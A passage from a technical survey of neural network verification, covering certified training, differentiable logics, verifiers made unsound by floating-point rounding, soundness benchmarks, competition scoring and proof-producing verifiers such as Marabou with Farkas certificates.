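Kaulen and colleagues also doubt that progress has been as steady as published results suggest. Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for provable robustness, and most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched 300 settings for each method and benchmark. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, classified 76.3% of unaltered images correctly and was provably robust on 60.9% of images. The best earlier result in their comparison was 67.6% and 57.1%, so part of the newer methods' apparent lead came from poor tuning of the older ones.

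At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% with proofs, about the same as the newer methods. That is only 3.3 percentage points more than Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018, and better verifiers may account for some of the difference. Progress has been greater on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For changes of up to 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 30.67%, while the best earlier result in the comparison was 27.73%.

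All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse, though holding back a fifth of the training images to do this may also have contributed to the drop.

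### What certified accuracy measures

Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is the usual architecture for such comparisons, and each network also has a wider version. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 10,000 test images per network, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

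| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
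| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The last column is standard accuracy minus the two columns before it. It should be the share of images that the network classified correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample. A misclassified image is already a counterexample, so the verifier shouldn't time out on it.

The gap between standard and certified accuracy thus reflects both real weaknesses in the network and failures of the verifier. In the first two rows, the wide network may be more robust than the smaller one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The two have nearly the same share of counterexamples, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts. If all the undecided properties hold, its true robust accuracy is 74.6%, against 72.6% for the smaller network.

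Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these runs alone took about 830 hours of computation. The benchmark consists of 60 properties from this set, 18 of which had timed out. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of allowing ever longer verification times. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds didn't change which settings performed best.

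A poor network can have a small gap between its standard and certified accuracy. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10% on both. The gap also doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost through certified training, because that loss lowers both figures. It covers only small changes to the pixels of particular test images, so it doesn't estimate how often the network will fail in use.

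### Turning logical formulas into losses

A network may need properties other than robustness, and robustness itself has several definitions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, warn that people may train a network for one property and verify another. For example, training might require that small input changes move each score by at most 0.02, while the verifier checks that the label stays the same. A network whose two highest scores for an input are 0.50 and 0.49 can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Cordeiro and colleagues want a single specification from which software generates both the training loss and the verification query.

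A differentiable logic translates a formula into a loss. For example, "score A is at least score B" can become B − A, which is zero or negative when the statement is true. The obvious choice for "P and Q" is the larger of the two statements' losses, because both must hold, and for "P or Q" it is the smaller.

Taking the larger loss causes trouble in training. If P has loss 2 and Q has loss 1.9, the gradient depends only on P, and training does nothing about Q. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed in 2020 that no way of combining two losses has all three of these properties:

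- "P and P" has the same loss as P.
- The grouping of a longer "and" makes no difference.
- Improving either part always improves the whole.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up the first property. Their logic, QLL, replaces the larger of the losses a and b with

(1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

For p = 5 and the losses 2 and 1.9, this gives about 2.09. P accounts for 62% of the gradient and Q for 38%, so training addresses both losses but gives more weight to the larger one. As p grows, the result approaches the exact maximum.

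Other translations have different drawbacks. In DL2, a logic from 2019, the loss is exactly 0 whenever the formula holds, so the gradient vanishes, which also leaves an attack with no direction in which to search for nearby violations. Fuzzy logics, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1, also have regions where the gradient vanishes. A translation based on signal temporal logic (STL) avoids such regions, but its result depends on how the parts of a formula are grouped.

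Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks with each translation and then tested the same formula in two ways, with a PGD attack and with the verifier Marabou. These are average results for robust classification of handwritten digits with ε = 0.2:

| Translation | Standard accuracy | Attack failed | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel (a fuzzy logic) | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
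| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Marabou disproved the property for more than 99% of the images it checked on the Gödel network, even though that network appeared the most robust under attack. The attack was probably weak because it relied on gradients from a loss with flat regions.

QLL did best here, but its results across the five training runs had a standard deviation of 23 points. Its advantage also depends on the property. For a simpler requirement with no "and" or "or", QLL and STL both reached 93.4%, while DL2 reached 24.2%, so much of the benefit seems to come from gradients that don't vanish. On a task about which faces of a die can be visible together, QLL reached only 14.7%. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

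Training with these logics always used attacks, so it minimised a lower bound on the worst logical loss. Kaulen and colleagues used plain IBP, which minimises an upper bound, and obtained proofs for about 94% of handwritten digits, even at the larger ε of 0.3. The networks, verifiers and time limits differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that translating the logic well into a loss does not replace training on an upper bound.

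A lower training loss is not a proof, whichever translation produces it. For example, if P and Q are both false, each with a loss of 0.1, QLL with p = 5 gives "P or Q" a loss of about −0.04, which would normally indicate that the formula is true. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the loss to whether the formula holds.

If the usual classification loss for an example, computed only from the pessimistic scores, is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct label must have the highest score throughout the region, apart from rounding error. An average loss below log 2 doesn't guarantee this for every example, and a low loss on the training images doesn't guarantee it for the test images, so each new input needs its own proof.

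## 2020 to 2026: verifiers that gave wrong answers

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of small image transformers holds, and no other tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Researchers already had other reasons to doubt a verdict of "holds", since *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites earlier reports of wrong results from Reluplex and from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

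A verifier can wrongly report that a property holds because of an ordinary bug, such as a skipped case, or because rounding inside the verifier makes a bound slightly too tight. It can also be right about the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes a slightly different function in floating-point arithmetic.

### How the order of addition matters

Most networks run in single precision, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that evaluates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000 and gets 0. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 1.

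A network can contain such a sum. Suppose the input x lies between 1 and 2, and the last layer computes

y = 100,000,000 + x − 100,000,000

In real arithmetic, y equals x, so the property y ≥ 0.5 holds. A deployed network that adds from left to right outputs 0 for every allowed input, so it always violates the property. A verifier that uses exact fractions would still report "holds", which is correct for the real-number function.

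A verifier that doesn't account for its own rounding errors can make the opposite mistake. If it also adds from left to right in single precision, it computes that y is always 0 and wrongly reports a proof that y ≤ 0.5, a bound that the real-number network violates.

The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the verifier adds from left to right, it gets a range of 0 to 8 for y, which contains both the true outputs and the deployed network's output. If it cancels the large numbers first, it gets 1 to 2. This range is correct for the real-number network, but it excludes the 0 that the deployed network outputs. Outward rounding protects against the verifier's own rounding errors, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a network that adds in a different order.

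### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit these differences in practice. They trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and attacked proofs of local robustness from MIPVerify. The method has three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves robustness and dim it until the proof only just succeeds. Lowering the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would make the proof fail.
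2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image on which the correct label has the smallest lead over the other labels.
3. Change small patches of this image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, and keep each change that reduces the lead on the deployed network. After 1,000 rounds, check whether the network gives the final image a wrong label.

The third step works because even such tiny changes make the accumulated rounding error vary almost at random, although no ReLU changes phase. The final image stays within the distance for which MIPVerify reported that no adversarial example exists.

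Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five routines for computing convolutions, all available in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases:

| Convolution routine | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
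| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which explains why it was the easiest target. In 18 cases the image from the second step already fooled the network without any random changes. Many attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time during the search, so a faster verifier would probably have helped the attacker.

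These numbers don't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary images, because the attack dims each image until the proof barely succeeds. But an attacker who can choose the input can do the same.

Incomplete verifiers are harder to attack in this way because their loose bounds leave a margin. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones. To fool it, Jia and Rinard had to design their own network, which has two labels. The second label's score is always 0.0000001, and the first label's score comes from a ReLU whose input is never above 0 in real arithmetic. CROWN therefore proves that the second label always scores higher. In floating-point arithmetic, the ReLU's input can be slightly above 0, and Jia and Rinard found inputs on which the first label scores higher for all five routines. A final layer can multiply both scores by ten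 million so that they don't look suspiciously small.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. The backdoor lets an attacker trigger a wrong label. This attack matters if people use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

Szász and colleagues (2025) examined verifiers that do control their own rounding. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defining networks and their floating-point arithmetic in the theorem prover Lean, summarises their argument that soundness for the real-number model doesn't automatically carry over to the deployed network. Szász and colleagues supported this argument with networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the machine's operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong answers on these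 networks.

### Sound rounding and its limits

A tempting fix is to verify slightly more than one needs, for example to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the rounding error fits into the gap, especially if an attacker designed the network. They discuss three better options:

- Exact solvers with fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors. They are slow, however, and their results apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic, which standard libraries don't offer.
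- Conservative solvers with outward rounding need less computation. They can also cover the deployed network's errors, but only for a known way of computing each layer. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a lower-precision chip would require a new analysis.
- Quantised networks restrict weights and values to a coarse grid. If the grid is coarse enough, every implementation can round its result to the same point, and the discrepancy disappears. Binarised networks are the extreme case.

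Some incomplete methods already tracked rounding errors in 2018 and 2019, at least for networks that compute each layer as a plain sum of products. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, only PyRAT's description includes a claim of floating-point soundness, and only for CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025, but its team chose one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its latest results. Jia and Rinard also asked developers of sound verifiers to say which implementations their guarantees cover, and the competition description doesn't specify this.

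α,β-CROWN lets users choose between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. More digits make rounding errors smaller but don't bound them, and they do nothing about a network that itself runs in 32 bits.

### Tests with known answers

Ordinary bugs in a verifier call for software testing, which requires problems with known answers. Most benchmarks lack known answers for the hard cases, where no tool can prove the property and no attack can find a counterexample.

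Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with counterexamples at known locations. For half of the inputs in each dataset, they chose a random point within the allowed distance and a random wrong label for it. They then trained the network with two conflicting aims, to give the wrong label at that point and the right label wherever an attack searched.

Two adjustments made this possible. First, training stops rewarding the wrong label once its lead reaches a set margin, because a large lead would make the counterexample easy to find. Second, the network trains on attacks from several recent rounds, since training on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues then ran a stronger attack and discarded every case where it succeeded. They also kept inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every property is false.

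SoundnessBench has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports "holds" for any of these 206 cases is wrong, whatever other tools report. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of these researchers also helped develop α,β-CROWN.

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas, each translated into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The translation resembles the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct verdict is "violated" for the satisfiable formulas and "holds" for the unsatisfiable ones.

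The networks need a second output to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. For example, the formula with the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" has no solution. The first condition becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), and the others have the same form. At x = y = 0.5, all four expressions equal 1, as if every condition were true. The second output is positive at such points, and the property counts an input as a counterexample only if this output is at most 0. A verifier that mishandles this limit would report a solution that doesn't exist.

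Both tests were part of the 2026 competition, with 60 problems from a smaller version of SoundnessBench and 100 from SAT ReLU. Ladner and colleagues report these results, in which "wrong" includes missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Verifier | SoundnessBench: holds | SoundnessBench: violated | SoundnessBench: wrong | SAT ReLU: holds | SAT ReLU: violated | SAT ReLU: wrong | Wrong in the whole regular track |
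|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 94 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 34 | 14 | 14 |

For α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple, every recorded error in the regular track occurred on one of these two tests, which suggests that the other benchmarks alone would not have revealed some faults. However, the published totals don't separate faulty counterexamples from false proofs, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate, an early prototype, has 955 wrong results, but its developer reports a last-minute bug that spoiled correct discoveries by making its counterexamples invalid.

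The counterexamples in SoundnessBench are well hidden from a standard attack, since the one in SuperSimple found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45, but this result should be treated with some caution because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck found 39, which is better evidence that a verifier can find them.

### Penalties and cross-checking

The competition's organisers raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 to discourage them. A tool now loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 of every 16 guesses (about 94%) are right. SobolBox, which bases its "holds" verdicts on sampling, fell just short of that rate on a benchmark of image generators, where it got 19 of 21 answers right and scored −110 points.

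The penalty deters wrong answers only up to a point, because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero in the final ranking. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270. It lost the roughly 89 ranking points that its right answers would have earned, but a hundred more errors would not have lowered its ranking score any further.

A tool is also penalized only if someone notices its error, and noticing a false "holds" normally takes a valid counterexample from another tool. This works well on the sentence classifiers, where counterexamples are easy to find, but badly on hard problems, where users have no simple way to check the verdict.

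The transformer benchmark from 2023 still has this weakness. In 2026, ACT returned 200 "holds" verdicts on it and received the full 100 ranking points, which reduced the score of α,β-CROWN, with 123 proofs, to 61.5. ACT's verdicts may be correct, but it was wrong on seven of 72 problems in a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits and on three ACAS Xu problems. ACT checks its computed bounds by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the results lie within them, but this catches an error only if one of the samples exposes it.

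Tools that share code can also return the same wrong result if that code has a bug. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use the same library to compute bounds, and several tools rely on Gurobi.

The 2026 rules allow counterexamples an output tolerance of 0.0001, because a tool's arithmetic may differ slightly from the reference program's. They allow no tolerance on inputs. A counterexample that needs the output tolerance cannot overrule a competitor's "holds", so a false "holds" can also survive if all the known counterexamples need it.

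The reference program is one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers run on a CPU. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid on every implementation. A counterexample that works only with the Winograd algorithm on a GPU could not count against another tool's answer of "holds", even if the deployed network used that algorithm.

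The organisers eventually want tools to provide a proof with every "holds" result. A sound proof checker would reject an invalid proof whether a bug or rounding in the verifier caused the error, but a valid proof about real numbers would still not account for rounding in the deployed network.

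## 2022 to 2026: verifiers that emit proofs

A verifier's "holds" result is a claim that a set of constraints has no solution. In 2022 Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to also output evidence for this claim. Marabou splits a query into cases until linear programming can rule out each one. A proof must therefore record the splits and, for each case, a reason its linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, supplies this reason.

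### Farkas' lemma

The inequalities x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 contradict each other, and adding them makes this obvious, because the sum is 0 ≤ −1. Longer lists of inequalities may need some multiplication first. Farkas' lemma states that this always works. If Av ≤ b is a list of linear inequalities in the variables v, exactly one of the following is true:

- Some v satisfies Av ≤ b.
- Some list of weights w, none of them negative, satisfies wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0.

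Here wᵀA and wᵀb are the two sides of the weighted sum of the inequalities. The weights w are called a Farkas certificate.

The two statements can't both be true. Suppose some v satisfies every inequality and w is a certificate. Inequalities stay true when multiplied by nonnegative weights and added together, so wᵀAv ≤ wᵀb. This is impossible because the left side is 0 and the right side is negative.

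The harder half of the lemma guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the inequalities have no solution. The verifier depends on this half because it has to find the weights, but a checker needs only the easier half.

### Certificates for the example network

To prove that y ≤ 2.5 holds for the example network, the verifier has to refute y ≥ 2.5 in the three cases that branch and bound produced. These weights do it:

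| Case | y equals | Weighted inequalities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | ReLU(z2) | 1 × (ReLU(z2) ≤ (z2 + 2)/2), 1/2 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1/2 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The query itself, written as −y ≤ −2.5, goes into each sum with weight 1. In the first case, with x1 − x2 in place of z2, the checker adds these four lines:

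- ReLU(z2) − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1
- x1/2 ≤ 1/2
- −x2/2 ≤ 1/2
- −ReLU(z2) ≤ −2.5

Everything on the left cancels, and the right sides add up to −0.5. The other two cases also end in 0 ≤ −0.5.

The checker must then confirm that the cases cover every input. Either z1 ≤ 0 or z1 ≥ 0, and the case z1 ≥ 0 splits into z2 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The cases overlap harmlessly where a value is exactly 0. A checker that skipped this step could accept a false claim. For example, y is 0 when both ReLUs are inactive, so an incomplete proof with only that case would seem to establish y ≤ 1.5, although the input (1, 1) gives y = 2.

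The first case also requires z2 to stay between −2 and 2, because the line (z2 + 2)/2 lies above the ReLU only in that range. Weights can prove these limits too. For example, x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 add up to z2 ≤ 2. But the step from the limits to the line uses a fact about ReLUs that doesn't follow from adding inequalities, so a proof format has to allow that step as a separate rule.

### How Marabou builds a proof

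Marabou stores the network as a list of equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. Isac and colleagues therefore use a variant of the lemma that gives each equation a weight, which may be negative. The checker adds up the weighted equations and computes the largest value the resulting expression could have within the limits. The equations require this expression to equal 0, so if its largest possible value is below 0, they can't all hold within the limits.

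For the case in which both ReLUs are active, let h1 and h2 be their outputs. The equations are:

1. x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
3. z1 − h1 = 0
4. z2 − h2 = 0
5. h1 + h2 − y = 0

Adding them with the weights in the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives 2x1 − y = 0. Since x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, the left side is at most −0.5, so it cannot equal 0.

Marabou doesn't have to search separately for this vector, because simplex adds multiples of equations to each other and the solver only has to keep track of the multiples. Tightened limits make the bookkeeping harder, because a run may tighten limits thousands of times and most of the new limits play no part in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, one justifying its current lower limit and one its upper limit, instead of storing a proof for each new limit. Whenever the solver tightens a limit,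 it combines the vectors of the limits it used, so that the new vector refers only to the limits in force at the start of the case. The memory this takes doesn't grow with the number of times limits are tightened.

A vector can prove a tighter limit than the one it was stored for. From h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4. The combined vector for y ≤ 4 is again (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but it proves y ≤ 2 because x2 cancels.

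The complete proof is a tree. Each inner node records a split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds either a vector or the name of a variable whose lower limit exceeds its upper limit. Nodes can also contain lemmas, which are limits that follow from a ReLU and not from the equations alone. For example, a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so if the solver has shown that the output is at most 5, the input is at most 5. The lemma names the rule and includes a vector that proves the limit on the output.

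The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the root contains the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and adds the corresponding equations and limits.
3. It checks the vector of each lemma and whether the rule is on an agreed list.
4. At each leaf, it computes the weighted sum and confirms that it can't reach 0.

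None of this involves simplex, choosing which ReLU to split, or even division. But checking time grows with the size of the tree, and a method that always produced short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, settling a major open question in complexity theory.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues used Marabou to check four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 properties hold, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 properties. It rejected 77 leaves in the other 16 proofs, probably because of rounding, and 55 of those leaves were in a single proof.

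A rejected leaf doesn't disprove the property, since the vector may be slightly wrong even when the case contains no counterexample. The team gave each of the 77 cases to cvc5, a general SMT solver, which proved in less than 20 seconds per case that none has a solution. General solvers had failed on whole ACAS Xu networks, but Marabou has already done most of the work by the time it reaches a leaf. If the SMT solver also produces a proof, that proof can replace the faulty leaf.

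Producing proofs lengthened Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. The true overhead was probably higher, because the team switched off the bound-tightening methods that didn't yet support proofs. Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so the proof doesn't cover that step.

The 2022 paper gives the number of leaves but not the full size of the proofs, which Isac and colleagues measured in a 2025 study. On 82 ACAS Xu properties, the average proof contained 302,021 vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each vector has one entry per equation, and a network with 300 ReLUs needs roughly 600 equations in Marabou's current encoding. An average proof could therefore hold up to about 180 million numbers, although many of them are zero. Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

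### A checker with its own correctness proof

Marabou's original C++ checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could accept a weighted sum that comes out negative only because of rounding. An ordinary programming error, such as the missing check for cases described above, would be worse than a rounding error.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced this program with one that has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Imandra is an interactive theorem prover whose language can also be run as code, so the proof is about the same code that runs. That code uses exact arithmetic.

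The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for a query, no values satisfy the query's equations, limits and ReLUs. The argument has three parts:

- **Leaves:** If the weighted sum is always negative, the linear constraints have no solution. This is the easy half of Farkas' lemma, and its proof takes nearly 200 lines with the auxiliary lemmas.
- **Splits:** Any solution of the query at a node is also a solution in at least one of its two branches.
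- **Induction:** If neither branch has a solution, the node has none, and this reasoning continues up to the root.

Desmartin and colleagues also had to prove that the list of inequalities used in the first part is equivalent to Marabou's table of equations and limits. Proving this in Imandra was not trivial, even though the equivalence looks obvious on paper.

They tested the checker on two sets of small networks, one for predicting vehicle collisions and one for steering a robot. It accepted all the proofs it received. These are the average times per query:

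| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker was thus roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ program on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues instead compare it with Marabou's solving time and report that checking a proof in Imandra takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as solving the query. They attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to data structures suited to proofs rather than speed, such as lists that store every entry of a mostly empty vector.

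The test left out 50 proofs larger than 5 MB. It also ran with the ReLU lemmas switched off, because Desmartin and colleagues had programmed the rules for these lemmas in Imandra but had not yet proved them sound. This is a serious gap in practice, since Marabou depends on the lemmas for larger networks. The exact checker therefore doesn't yet cover the kind of proof that Marabou produced for ACAS Xu.

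### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou records a lemma as soon as it finds one, before anyone can know whether the proof will need it. Isac and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary lemmas in two steps.

The first step works backwards from each leaf. The weighted sum at a leaf uses only certain limits, and the solver records which lemma produced each one. Those lemmas have their own vectors, which may depend on earlier lemmas, and so on. Any lemma that this search never reaches can be removed.

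The second step uses the slack in a contradiction. In the example, each weighted sum is at most −0.5, although anything below 0 would do. Suppose a lemma had lowered the limit on ReLU(z2) from 2.3 to 2 in the case z1 ≤ 0. Without this lemma, the sum could reach −0.2, which is still a contradiction, so the proof doesn't need it. The algorithm sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute to the sum and removes the smallest contributions first until the slack runs out. (As printed, it also removes a lemma whose contribution would use up the slack exactly. At a leaf this would leave a sum of 0, which is no contradiction, but a correct checker would reject the result.)

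A second version first removes the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, in the hope that those can then go too. It gave these average results:

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
| Safety of controllers | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
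| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

The proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by roughly 30% to 88%. Most of the reduction came from the first step. For the digit networks, which have seven layers of 250 ReLUs, the C++ checker took longer to check the original, unreduced proofs than Marabou had taken to find them.

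The solver also deletes unused lemmas during the run, once it has finished the part of the tree where they apply. The memory this saved outweighed the modest extra time. With the first step alone, none of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory, and Marabou settled 151 of them instead of 123. Adding the second step made the proofs slightly smaller but lowered the number of settled queries to 148, or 140 for the version in the table.

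### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a proof is to shrink the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes proofs in two parts. The first part shows that a smaller network satisfies the property, and the second shows that the smaller network allows every output of the original, so the original satisfies the property too.

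Suppose that both inputs to the example network lie between 0.9 and 1. Then z2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.1. An abstract network can drop this ReLU and add an unknown number e from that range:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + e, with 0 ≤ e ≤ 0.1

Since x1 + x2 is at most 2, y is at most 2.1, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split. For the second part, the checker only has to repeat the interval arithmetic that produced the range of e.

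The proposed method combines Marabou with CORA, which can merge neurons whose values lie in similar ranges. It would first verify the abstract network without recording anything, refining the network where necessary, and produce the two proofs only after verification succeeds. Marabou can already treat an unknown such as e as an extra input with its own bounds.

The paper predicts smaller proofs because the networks are smaller, but it describes work in progress, with no implementation or measurements yet. The gain may disappear for properties that hold only narrowly, because each refinement brings back some of the neurons the abstraction removed.

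### Learning from a contradiction

Certificates may also speed up the search. Suppose a verifier splits on the example's second ReLU and then on its first. In the case z2 ≥ 0 and z1 ≤ 0, it can refute y ≥ 2.5 with the weights from the first row of the earlier table. None of these weights belongs to the constraint z2 ≥ 0, so the contradiction depends only on the first ReLU being inactive. The verifier can record the clause "the first ReLU is active" and skip the case z2 ≤ 0 and z1 ≤ 0.

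Isac and colleagues suggested using certificates in this way in 2022, and Isac, Refaeli and others later took up the idea in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (2025). A solver that produces proofs has to compute the vectors anyway, so it could use them for both purposes. The clause excludes more cases when fewer decisions lead to the contradiction, so the search for slack is useful here as well.

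NeuralSAT already learns clauses from contradictions, and its search has the right form for a proof of this kind. Each clause would need evidence that the phase combination it excludes is impossible. When NeuralSAT finds the contradiction with a linear program, a Farkas vector can serve as that evidence. A lighter format could store only the tree of phase decisions and have the checker solve a linear program at each leaf. The file would be much smaller, but the checker would have to include a linear programming solver or rely on an external one.

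### Binarised networks

Certificates are simplest where no real numbers occur. In a binarised network, let a, b and c be 1 if an input agrees with its weight and 0 if it doesn't. A neuron with a threshold of two outputs +1 if a + b + c ≥ 2. Suppose earlier layers allow at most one of any two inputs to agree:

- a + b ≤ 1
- a + c ≤ 1
- b + c ≤ 1

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, but an output of +1 would require 2(a + b + c) ≥ 4, so the neuron can't output +1. The checker only has to add small integers to confirm this.

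The same proof is possible with ordinary clauses such as "a or b", but a direct translation can be enormous. Without extra variables, expressing "at least 51 of 101 inputs agree" takes about 2 × 10^29 clauses, one for each group of 51 inputs, because every such group must contain an input that agrees. Practical translations add variables to avoid this. A solver and checker that work directly with counts need no translation, so there is no translation program that also has to be correct. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* is about certificates for these networks.

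Exact arithmetic doesn't make the search easy, however. The 2026 competition produced no proved properties of binarised networks to certify.

### Proposals for exact certificates

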